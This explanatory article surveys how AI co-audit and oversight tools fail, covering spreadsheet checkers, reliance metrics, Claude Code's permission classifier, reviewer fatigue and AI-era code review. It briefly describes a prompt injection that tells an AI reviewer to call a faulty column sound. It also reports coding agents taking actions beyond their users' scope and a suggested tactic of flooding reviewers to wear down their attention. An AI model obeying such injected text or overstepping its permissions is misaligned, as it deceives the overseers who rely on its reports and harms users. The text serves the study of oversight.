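# Failure modes of AI co-audit tools

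## What co-audit tools do and the five ways they fail

A co-audit tool helps a person check a particular piece of AI-generated output, such as a block of code, a summary, a spreadsheet column or an action an AI agent proposes. The term comes from Microsoft Research. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) defines co-audit as "any tool-assisted human experience for audit", where audit means the systematic review of one AI response.

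A co-audit tool may or may not use AI itself. ChatProtect, for example, samples several answers from a language model and tests where they disagree, and the user can then inspect the affected sentences. An ordinary debugger for spreadsheet formulas also counts as a co-audit tool if a model wrote the formula being checked. A chat window that only typesets a model's mathematics does not count, because it offers no systematic way to review the answer.

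The reviewer is the human who decides whether to accept an output. An AI reviewer is a program that reviews outputs. The audit layer consists of the tools, permissions and people between an AI output and its acceptance.

### Prompt, response, audit

Gordon and colleagues describe work with a generative model as a cycle. A person with some intent writes a prompt. The model responds, perhaps after calling other software. The person then compares the response with the intent and reaches one or more of three verdicts:

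- They are satisfied, and the cycle ends.
- The response contains a mistake. They repair it by hand or send an updated prompt.
- The intent itself was mistaken. They revise what they want, then prompt again or make the repair directly.

On this account, a mistake is any mismatch between response and intent, so even a true statement can be a mistake. In a later workshop version of the paper, Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Eritrea and answers that Cairo is the capital of Egypt. They illustrate the third verdict with a user who asks for a "polite" email. A co-audit tool warns that the word "demand" may not be polite, and the user realises that they wanted a "formal" email instead. The warning helped, but only as a side effect, and the 2024 version sets mistaken intents aside as too broad a problem.

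Some products now clarify the user's intent before the model acts. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a "plan mode" for an AI agent in Excel. The agent asks clarifying questions and writes a plan of at most seven steps, which the user can edit before any cell changes. The 24 participants preferred it to an agent that started work at once, and they spent less effort refining the result. The finished workbooks did not differ notably between the two agents. Microsoft has since released a plan mode in Excel Copilot.

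### ColDeco: checking a generated column

Co-audit was first tested on spreadsheets, partly because spreadsheet errors can affect decisions made elsewhere. When Microsoft presented its spreadsheet tools in 2023, it cited a 2010 Harvard economic analysis that informed austerity measures in Greece and relied on a spreadsheet with multiple errors.

ColDeco, one of those tools, lets people inspect a generated column without reading the code behind it. In the worked example in *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023), an analyst has a table of 11 people and asks a language model for a column of their initials. The first few rows look right, and so does ColDeco's plain-language description of the calculation (the first letters of the first, middle and last names, in that order). ColDeco then groups the rows by how the calculation behaves on them and shows one row from each group. The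 calculation produces initials for nine rows and nothing for the other two.

To find out why, the analyst splits the calculation into helper columns, which put the intermediate results back into the table. The two people have no middle name, so taking the first letter of the empty cell fails, and the failure carries through to the final column.

Ferdowsi and colleagues then asked 24 spreadsheet users to judge four generated columns, two correct and two with bugs in a few rows, with seven minutes for each. Everyone had helper columns for two of the four tasks. Helper columns brought no significant improvement. On one of the harder tasks, six of the 12 people with helper columns reached a wrong diagnosis, compared with three of the 12 without them. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance, but those with helper columns were also significantly less confident. They had to split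 the formula four times to reach the values that mattered, and Ferdowsi and colleagues suspect that this overwhelmed them. Participants still rated helper columns 4.5 out of 5 for inspecting values, so satisfaction with a checking tool is weak evidence that it improves checking.

### Audits of whole systems

Two related activities resemble co-audit in name or method. One is the algorithmic audit, which examines an AI system as a whole, for instance by querying it repeatedly to see whether it treats groups of people differently, or by reviewing whether its development met an organisation's ethical standards. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow of this kind. AI agents help a human auditor probe a target system for harmful outputs and write up the findings, and another agent pools the findings from many sessions for the people responsible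 for the system.

Benchmark evaluation also assesses the whole system, by scoring a model on a fixed suite of tasks. The analyst with the initials column can learn very little about the two empty rows from a high score. Co-audit instead starts from the output in hand. But judging whether a co-audit tool is good requires evaluating it over many outputs, and the measures further down are used for this evaluation.

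### From workshop hypotheses to five failures

Gordon and colleagues listed ways co-audit itself could go wrong. Attackers who know what a tool can detect could shape their attacks around its weak points, or compromise the tool to gain access to the user's information. Users could under-rely on the tool because it gives them too much to verify or because they don't trust it. They could over-rely on it if it seems human, or if they misunderstand what it is meant to do and how accurate it is. Using AI together with co-audit could also make it unclear who is responsible for a harmful error.

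These were hypotheses from a one-day internal workshop in May 2023, whose participants all worked for Microsoft. The paper calls for other researchers to help validate them and the proposed mitigations, such as stating which kinds of error a tool covers. The paper's only real-world example of a failure was the lawyer who asked ChatGPT to confirm citations it had invented. Researchers have since tested parts of the list. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), for example, AI-written explanations made people more reliant on AI answers and worse at detecting wrong ones.

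The list includes overload only as a cause of under-reliance, but overload can also cause over-reliance, so it should be a separate failure. That makes five failures, shown here with imagined examples from the initials spreadsheet.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | The reviewer has more material to check than they can examine with care. | Thirty generated columns arrive together, each with its own helper columns. |
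| Over-reliance | The reviewer accepts the tool's advice when it is wrong, or treats its silence as proof that nothing is wrong. | The tool shows no odd group of rows, and the analyst never notices that two people share the same initials. |
| Under-reliance | The reviewer rejects or ignores the tool's advice when it is right. | The analyst takes the two empty results for a display glitch. |
| Responsibility blur | Nobody is sure who must answer for an output that a reviewer accepted after a tool-assisted check. | Two people's records get mixed up. The analyst blames the tool, and its maker blames the analyst. |
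| Attack on the audit layer | Someone compromises the tool or manipulates what it reads. | A form response contains text telling an AI reviewer to report the column as sound. |

The last example is a prompt injection, which is text written into the material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction.

One failure can cause another. An analyst with thirty columns and an hour to check them may fall into over-reliance and approve every column the tool did not flag. The same analyst may instead start closing warnings unread, including correct ones. Either habit helps an attacker, who can succeed by avoiding a warning in the first case and even after triggering one in the second. Blanket approval also contributes to responsibility blur, since the record names a person who did not assess the columns.

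### Flags, false alarms and missed faults

A flag is a tool's warning that something in the output may be wrong. A false alarm is a flag on something correct. Precision and recall measure how well a tool flags faults. Precision is the share of its flags that point to real faults, and recall is the share of real faults it flags.

Precision depends on how common faults are. Suppose a sheet has 1,000 generated cells, 20 of them faulty, and a tool flags 90% of the faulty cells and 5% of the sound ones. It raises 18 correct flags and 49 false alarms. Recall is 90%, but precision is only 27%, so the reviewer meets nearly three false alarms for every real fault flagged. Making the tool less sensitive would usually reduce false alarms but miss more faults. Low precision adds to overload and leads reviewers to ignore the tool. The harm from low recall is harder to notice because nobody sees the missed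 faults.

Reviewers can make two kinds of error by relying on such a tool. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as changing a correct formula after a false alarm. An omission error is missing a fault because the tool did not flag it. Both can result from automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence.

### Measuring reliance

Suppose a tool gives a reviewer 100 pieces of advice, each flagging part of an output. Eighty are right and 20 are false alarms. The reviewer accepts 72 of the right ones and 12 of the false alarms.

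| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong advice | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| All advice | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Under-reliance is the share of correct advice that the reviewer rejected, which here is 8 of 80, or 10%. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the reviewer accepted, which is 12 of 20, or 60%. Neither rate can be worked out from the overall acceptance rate of 84% alone.

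The acceptance rate also doesn't measure how good the decisions were. This reviewer decided correctly 80 times, by accepting 72 correct flags and dismissing 8 false alarms. Accepting every flag unread would also have produced 80 correct decisions. A second reviewer could accept all 80 correct flags and only 4 false alarms, and decide correctly 96 times. A third could accept every false alarm and 64 of the correct flags, and decide correctly 64 times. All three reviewers have an acceptance rate of 84%.

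Real figures can look much like the invented ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. That works out at about 70% acceptance, 28% under-reliance and 61% over-reliance. Their final judgements were right about 64% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all the advice.

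The same experiment shows why accuracy can be a misleading measure. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with explanations. The second group was more accurate (66.9% against 61.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% of cases against 43.8%). These participants agreed more often with a system that was usually right, but showed no better ability to tell when it was wrong.

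Published reliance rates are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. The 12 false alarms that the first reviewer accepted are 60% of the wrong advice, 14% of the advice accepted and 12% of all advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed set of measures. One formula they list for over-reliance takes only the cases in which people were right at first and changed their minds, and divides them by all the cases in which person and AI initially disagreed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports over-reliance in 1.7% of the cases in which the humans were initially correct. That figure is not comparable with the 61%, because the definition differs and the task was not pricing cars.

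These narrower measures exist because a false alarm does not mislead a reviewer who already believed that a sound formula was faulty. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the general point that reliance cannot be inferred when a person's first judgement matched the advice. To check for a match, researchers need people to record a judgement before they see the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments did in at least part of their design. Mishra and colleagues did not collect first judgements, so their 61% includes people who would have made the same mistake alone.

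Most of this evidence also comes from settings simpler than co-audit. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited novices, and Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly studied these measures where each case has one known answer. Generated code or text, by contrast, can be partly right, and a reviewer can accept it with changes. The studies also measured over-reliance more often (13) than under-reliance (8).

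None of these rates covers faults that the tool fails to flag, so those need a separate count. Suppose the output in the worked example contained 20 more faults that the tool did not flag. There would then be 100 real faults, and recall would be 80%. The reviewer would have acted on 72 of them and left 28 in place, 8 because the reviewer dismissed correct flags and 20 because the tool did not flag them. With 200 unflagged faults instead of 20, recall would drop to 29%, but the under-reliance and over-reliance rates would not change.

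Counting silent misses requires some independent knowledge of where the faults are. One source is a slower, more thorough check of a sample. Another is seeded errors, which are faults that someone inserts on purpose to measure how often reviewers catch them. Seeded errors represent only the kinds of fault that the person inserting them thought of.

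## Approving a coding agent's commands

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming work by editing files and running commands on a developer's computer. A developer can inspect finished code before using it, but a command takes effect as soon as it runs. It might delete a database or upload a password, and the finished code would not show it. Many coding agents therefore stop before running such a command and display a permission prompt, which shows the command and asks the reviewer to allow or reject it.

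Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation covers the options in Claude Code, the coding agent sold by the AI company Anthropic. Three of them matter here:

- In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network.
- In plan mode, it studies the code and writes a plan, and it normally edits nothing until the user approves that plan.
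- In auto mode, a second AI model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its subscriptions, and it has since extended the default to every plan. The classifier, an AI reviewer, has taken over most of the approving that people used to do in this product.

### Approval rates and approval fatigue

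Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93% and attributed part of the problem to approval fatigue, in which people who approve many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because most commands are routine. If one in 100 deserved rejection, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The plan figure is also a poor baseline, because many plan rejections may be ordinary revisions. A user who rejects a plan in Claude Code stays in plan mode and tells the agent what to change.

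By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to cover almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off.

Some developers also admit to approving commands without much thought. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the point of being faster.

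Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for everyone else was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. But developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve four of the seven types without close review.

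### One dangerous command per session

Seeded errors avoid the problem with approval rates because the researchers know which command the reviewer should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

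The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, the testers and the classifier both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
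| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, about 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too.

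This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way alongside a classifier. They might read prompts more closely if they saw only a few a day, or they might over-rely on the classifier and barely read a command they knew it had already passed. The experiment tested neither condition.

Catch rates also don't count false alarms, so a reviewer who rejected every command would score 100%. Anthropic's August announcement doesn't give the number of safe commands that the testers or the classifier blocked. In the earlier engineering article, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, which Anthropic treated as its false-alarm rate. Where dangerous commands are rare, even a rate that low can produce more false alarms than correct blocks. Auto mode makes these errors less disruptive by reporting the block to the agent, which usually finds another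 way to proceed without interrupting the user.

### Why fresh reviewers also missed the danger

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but even early in a session they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

The decline explains only roughly 4% of the 910 misses. If all 1,053 testers had performed at the early rate, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, a difference of 36. This estimate counts only the fatigue that built up during the session. Testers may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, which would already have lowered the early rate.

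Commands can also be hard to judge from their text. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the same command in two workspaces, but it is harmful in only one, because its effects depend on what the workspace contains. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell the two cases apart. This difficulty probably explains less of Anthropic's result, since its researchers chose clearly dangerous commands.

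Even people who make an effort can check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven. They read plain-language descriptions rather than commands, and the session was short. More than a third of the actions gave them a reason to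 refuse, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among dozens of routine prompts. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions mattered most.

The perceived consequences of an action also seem to have affected whether people allowed it. Of the 34 people in Yan's experiment, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

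### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers can leave it running without interruption. It also commissioned the experiment. Its announcement gives overall results but doesn't list the dangerous commands. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, accepted that constant approval doesn't make people safe, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting prompt injection.

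The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them more willing to approve commands. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. People protecting their employer's live database might block more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful.

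The 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands, and the classifier does worse when the danger depends on what the user meant to permit. In an earlier Anthropic test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without agreeing to overwrite its history.

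An outside test produced worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents requests that were deliberately unclear about the task's limits. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions that exceeded those limits and blocked 19 of the 52 that stayed within them. The classifiers in the other two products approved 80% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. When the same 24 Claude Code actions were checked repeatedly, the number approved ranged from 10 to 16.

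But the classifiers often had no access to the limits. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that were in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, then reran the classifiers on the same actions. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false-alarm rate from 42% to 2%. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be.

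Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker than its experimental evidence. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and an AI model graded the harm in each one. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

These are shares of the flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the safety systems flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Users may also choose different modes for different kinds of work.

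None of these problems is likely to reverse the result for obviously dangerous commands, where the classifier caught more than six times as many as people did. But they make the size of its advantage in ordinary work uncertain.

### What auto mode leaves to the user

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. It then allows most file reading and most edits inside the project folder. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands.

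As Anthropic described the original design, the classifier first runs a fast check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower check that reconsiders whatever the first one blocked. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The user still has to define the task, and results from Yang and colleagues suggest that this matters more once a classifier approves the commands. A person reviewing a command can remember that some files belong to a colleague, but the classifier may not have that information unless the user has mentioned it. Users can state limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will then block matching actions. However, Claude Code may drop earlier messages when it shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written rule when the user needs a guarantee.

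Writing rules in advance also has problems. Some participants in Yan's experiment set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts. They then approved 66.8% of the actions that went beyond the request, compared with 40.3% among people who had set no rules and decided on every action individually.

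In its August announcement, Anthropic also recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. It had conceded in an earlier engineering article that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reviewed every action carefully.

This advice is sensible only if people review those changes better than the testers reviewed their prompts. They may, because such changes are rarer and affect their own systems. But high stakes don't guarantee attention. Wu and colleagues found that, for six of the seven action types, developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did.

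Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that organisations should design review work around human limits. They suggest grouping related actions so that a person can judge them together, reserving approval for decisions that need human judgement, and rotating reviewers or enforcing breaks. They also suggest seeding errors, as Anthropic's experiment did once in each session. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't test how well these measures work for coding agents.

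### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Before Anthropic published its results, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) used a simulation to study how many actions a person should review. In the simulation, an AI-assisted program gives each proposed action a risk score. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the reviewer, who becomes less reliable as the reviews add up.

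Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, who built a system that takes a person's accumulated workload into account when it decides whether to hand them a case. In Turan's version, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

Here l is the number of actions the reviewer has received so far, and C is the number they can review before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review, to 0.5 at the 50th review and 0.2 at the 65th, and stays at 0.2 after that.

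Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled actions, most of which needed human approval or an outright block. Dangerous actions could get through because the program never sent them to the reviewer, or because the reviewer was too tired to catch them. The safest policy sent only part of the list to the reviewer:

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when sending everything |
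|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The formula explains most of this. With C = 25 and dangerous actions spread evenly through the queue, a reviewer who received all 125 actions would miss about 52% of the dangerous ones. A reviewer who received 80 actions (64% of the list) would miss about 36% of the dangerous ones in that shorter queue. The shorter queue is safer overall as long as the program lets few dangerous actions through. Turan's totals differ somewhat from these estimates because they also include the program's misses and depend on where the dangerous actions fall in the queue.

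Turan acknowledges that the fatigue curve is an assumption and proposes a human study to measure it. Neither the two-point decline nor the floor of 0.2 comes from measurements of real reviewers, and the finding that more review can make a system less safe follows from assuming this kind of decline. The model also suggests a security risk, since someone could deliberately flood a reviewer with requests to wear down their attention.

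Anthropic's later figures support the curve's downward direction but not its starting point. Turan's reviewer starts with a catch rate of 100% and never falls below 20%, whereas Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. For reviewers like them, cutting the number of prompts could at best keep the catch rate near 17%. Raising it would require prompts that are easier to judge, or a check that doesn't depend on the person reading them.

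## Code review at a large software company

Programmers who share a codebase usually submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes with a description of what they do. In code review, one or more colleagues read the changes, ask for corrections and decide whether to approve them for merging into the shared code. Companies use review to catch faults and spread knowledge of the code through a team. Reading a pull request takes much longer than answering a permission prompt, and AI tools have made pull requests larger and more numerous.

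Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. They don't name the company, but three of the four researchers work at Microsoft and the fourth did the study as an intern there.

Most of the interviewees were among the heaviest reviewers in two very large code repositories. For the survey, the researchers randomly sampled 50,000 people who had recently commented on code and emailed 28,130 of them in July and August 2026. About 9% gave usable answers and 6% finished the survey. The low response rate could bias the results in either direction, since overloaded reviewers may have had no time to answer or may have been especially keen to complain.

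### How much the load has grown

Of the respondents who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with reviews and 22% said it had become easier. The same share, 56%, felt more mentally drained by review than before, while 24% disagreed. Other experiences changed as follows:

| Experience | More often than before | Less often than before |
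|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

The question about keeping up had 825 answers, but the others had only about 280 to 320 each. Respondents also reported improvements, including better descriptions and fewer cases of the same mistakes recurring across pull requests.

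These answers rely on memory, but records from other companies also show a large increase in volume. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

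People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number without human review rose about ninefold. For every 100 pull requests at the start, people reviewed 89 and did not review 11. By the end, those 100 had grown to 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and did not review 99. Much of the extra reviewing was light. The typical reviewer approved about twice as many pull requests without comment, but still commented on only about three a month.

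*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average code change at Meta grew by 105.9% in lines of code over a year, and that each developer submitted 51% more changes. Together, these figures imply that each developer submitted roughly three times as much code. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

### From more code to weaker review

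Newman and colleagues trace a chain of causes, based mostly on the interviews. AI tools let developers produce more and larger pull requests, sometimes without understanding them. Managers who see how fast AI writes code expect more output, which adds pressure to approve quickly. Reviewers get tired and read less closely or miss some changes. Faults and unnecessary code then build up as technical debt, which makes later work harder. The team may also lose track of how its own software works, a problem known as cognitive debt.

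One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved its intended problem but would have broken the way everyone viewed their mail 99% of the time. The team noticed only after merging it.

The evidence is weaker towards the end of this chain. The survey supports the claims about size, pressure, fatigue and thoroughness, but it found no significant change in how often pull requests were merged before a respondent who wanted to review them could do so. Respondents were also split on whether review had become less useful for understanding the codebase (43% agreed, 38% disagreed). The evidence for growing technical debt comes from interviewees' impressions. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. That counts against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure could miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

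Less thorough review could also partly reflect a sensible division of labour between reviewers and AI tools. In the Newman survey, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and purpose. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI tools cleared up many small errors first. Whether this division is safe depends on what the tools miss, and 54% of respondents said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time.

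### Authors who cannot explain their changes

Reviewers used to be able to ask the author why a piece of code was there. One interviewee now hears that the AI "just did this and I left it like that." Another described trying to coach an author's AI tool through review comments while the author passed messages along. The reviewer then has to work out what the code does and whether anyone needs it, which the author should have done before submitting it.

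Reviewers used to read less closely when they knew the author usually wrote sound code. That track record is less useful if they can't tell how much of a change the author wrote or checked. One interviewee said every pull request now needed the scrutiny they would give an intern's work.

An AI tool can write a clear description of a code change even when the programmer who submitted it doesn't understand it, so a clear description is weak evidence that anyone has checked the code. This may be why respondents reported both better descriptions and more programmers who couldn't justify their changes.

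*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reviewability debt" for the explanation, testing and ownership that reviewers must supply when the code's author hasn't. It reports a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents didn't reject pull requests simply because AI had written them, but they wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change that fitted the project, evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code once merged. Without such a person, responsibility becomes unclear well before any question of legal liability arises, because the code's author and the reviewer can each assume that the other understood it.

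### Why AI review may not relieve the overload

In the Newman survey of developers, 82% of respondents had already used AI to help with reviewing, and four in five of these used it at least half the time. Developers used it to explain unfamiliar changes, draft comments and decide which parts needed attention.

Newman and colleagues found that none of their four measures of AI review use and exposure was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had personally used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't. Still, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% said it had made them worse, and 68% said it had made them faster.

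These results are compatible. A reviewer who handles 10 pull requests a week without AI, at 30 minutes each, would spend five hours on them. If a colleague had 20 pull requests and AI cut the time for each from 30 minutes to 20, the colleague would save more than three hours but still spend six hours and 40 minutes. If heavy loads lead people to use AI, its users will look more overloaded even when it helps them. One interviewee said he built his own review agent because he could have spent eight hours a day on code review.

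AI review might also increase the load by attracting more pull requests. GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, introduced an AI reviewer in February 2025. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared changes over time in the work of 689 project maintainers who began using it and 1,902 who didn't. Adopters reviewed about 10% more pull requests than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while those from automated accounts kept rising.

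The AI reviewer seemed to speed up some of this work. At any given moment, human-written pull requests it had reviewed were about 4% more likely to be merged than those it hadn't, while reviewed pull requests from automated accounts were about 21% less likely to be merged. Most of these accounts ran fixed routines, such as updating software components, and weren't AI agents. Maintainers chose when to adopt the tool, and if they adopted it when they expected a busy period, the extra submissions might have come anyway.

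The 78% figure has a different weakness, which is that reviewers rarely find out about the faults they missed and so can't easily judge whether their reviews have improved. ColDeco's users rated its helper columns highly but didn't diagnose errors any better. In the Newman survey, 46% said that at least half the time, after relying on AI, they worried they hadn't looked closely enough. Separate groups of respondents answered the questions about review quality and about keeping up, so the survey can't show whether the people who felt that AI had improved their reviews were the ones who kept up.

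### Review rates on GitHub

Public projects provide evidence that doesn't depend on reviewers' opinions of their own work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed merged pull requests from 2,135 GitHub repositories with AI-related projects. Where they found no trace of AI use, someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of pull requests, roughly the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower where they found such traces.

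This gap disappeared when they gave more weight to repositories with many regular contributors instead of those with many pull requests, so it seems to come from projects with many submissions per person involved. Many AI tools leave no trace, so the group without detected AI use probably includes some AI-assisted changes.

Review comments declined more clearly. In June 2026, reviewers left 54% fewer comments per 1,000 lines than in early 2024 on changes without traces of AI, and 64% fewer on changes with them. But much of this decline reflects larger pull requests, which had grown by well over half. Based on the monthly totals, reviewers left about 1.45 comments per reviewed pull request in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, a drop of about a quarter, with almost no difference between the two groups.

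Human review fell most for 42 accounts that used automation to submit pull requests in bulk, each merging at least 300 in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but 20% in June 2026.

Other GitHub data suggest that human review of AI-written code has become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agent-written code gets less independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as the author, and more if the developer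 counts as a reviewer.

Experience with AI-written code may also make reviewers less demanding. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The change took place over months, unlike the decline among Anthropic's testers, which happened within a single session. But the study didn't measure code quality, and the agents may have improved enough to deserve more approvals.

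### Remedies for overload

Newman and colleagues asked developers which changes to working practice helped most. These were the five most popular:

| Measure | Had used it or seen it used | Ranked it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
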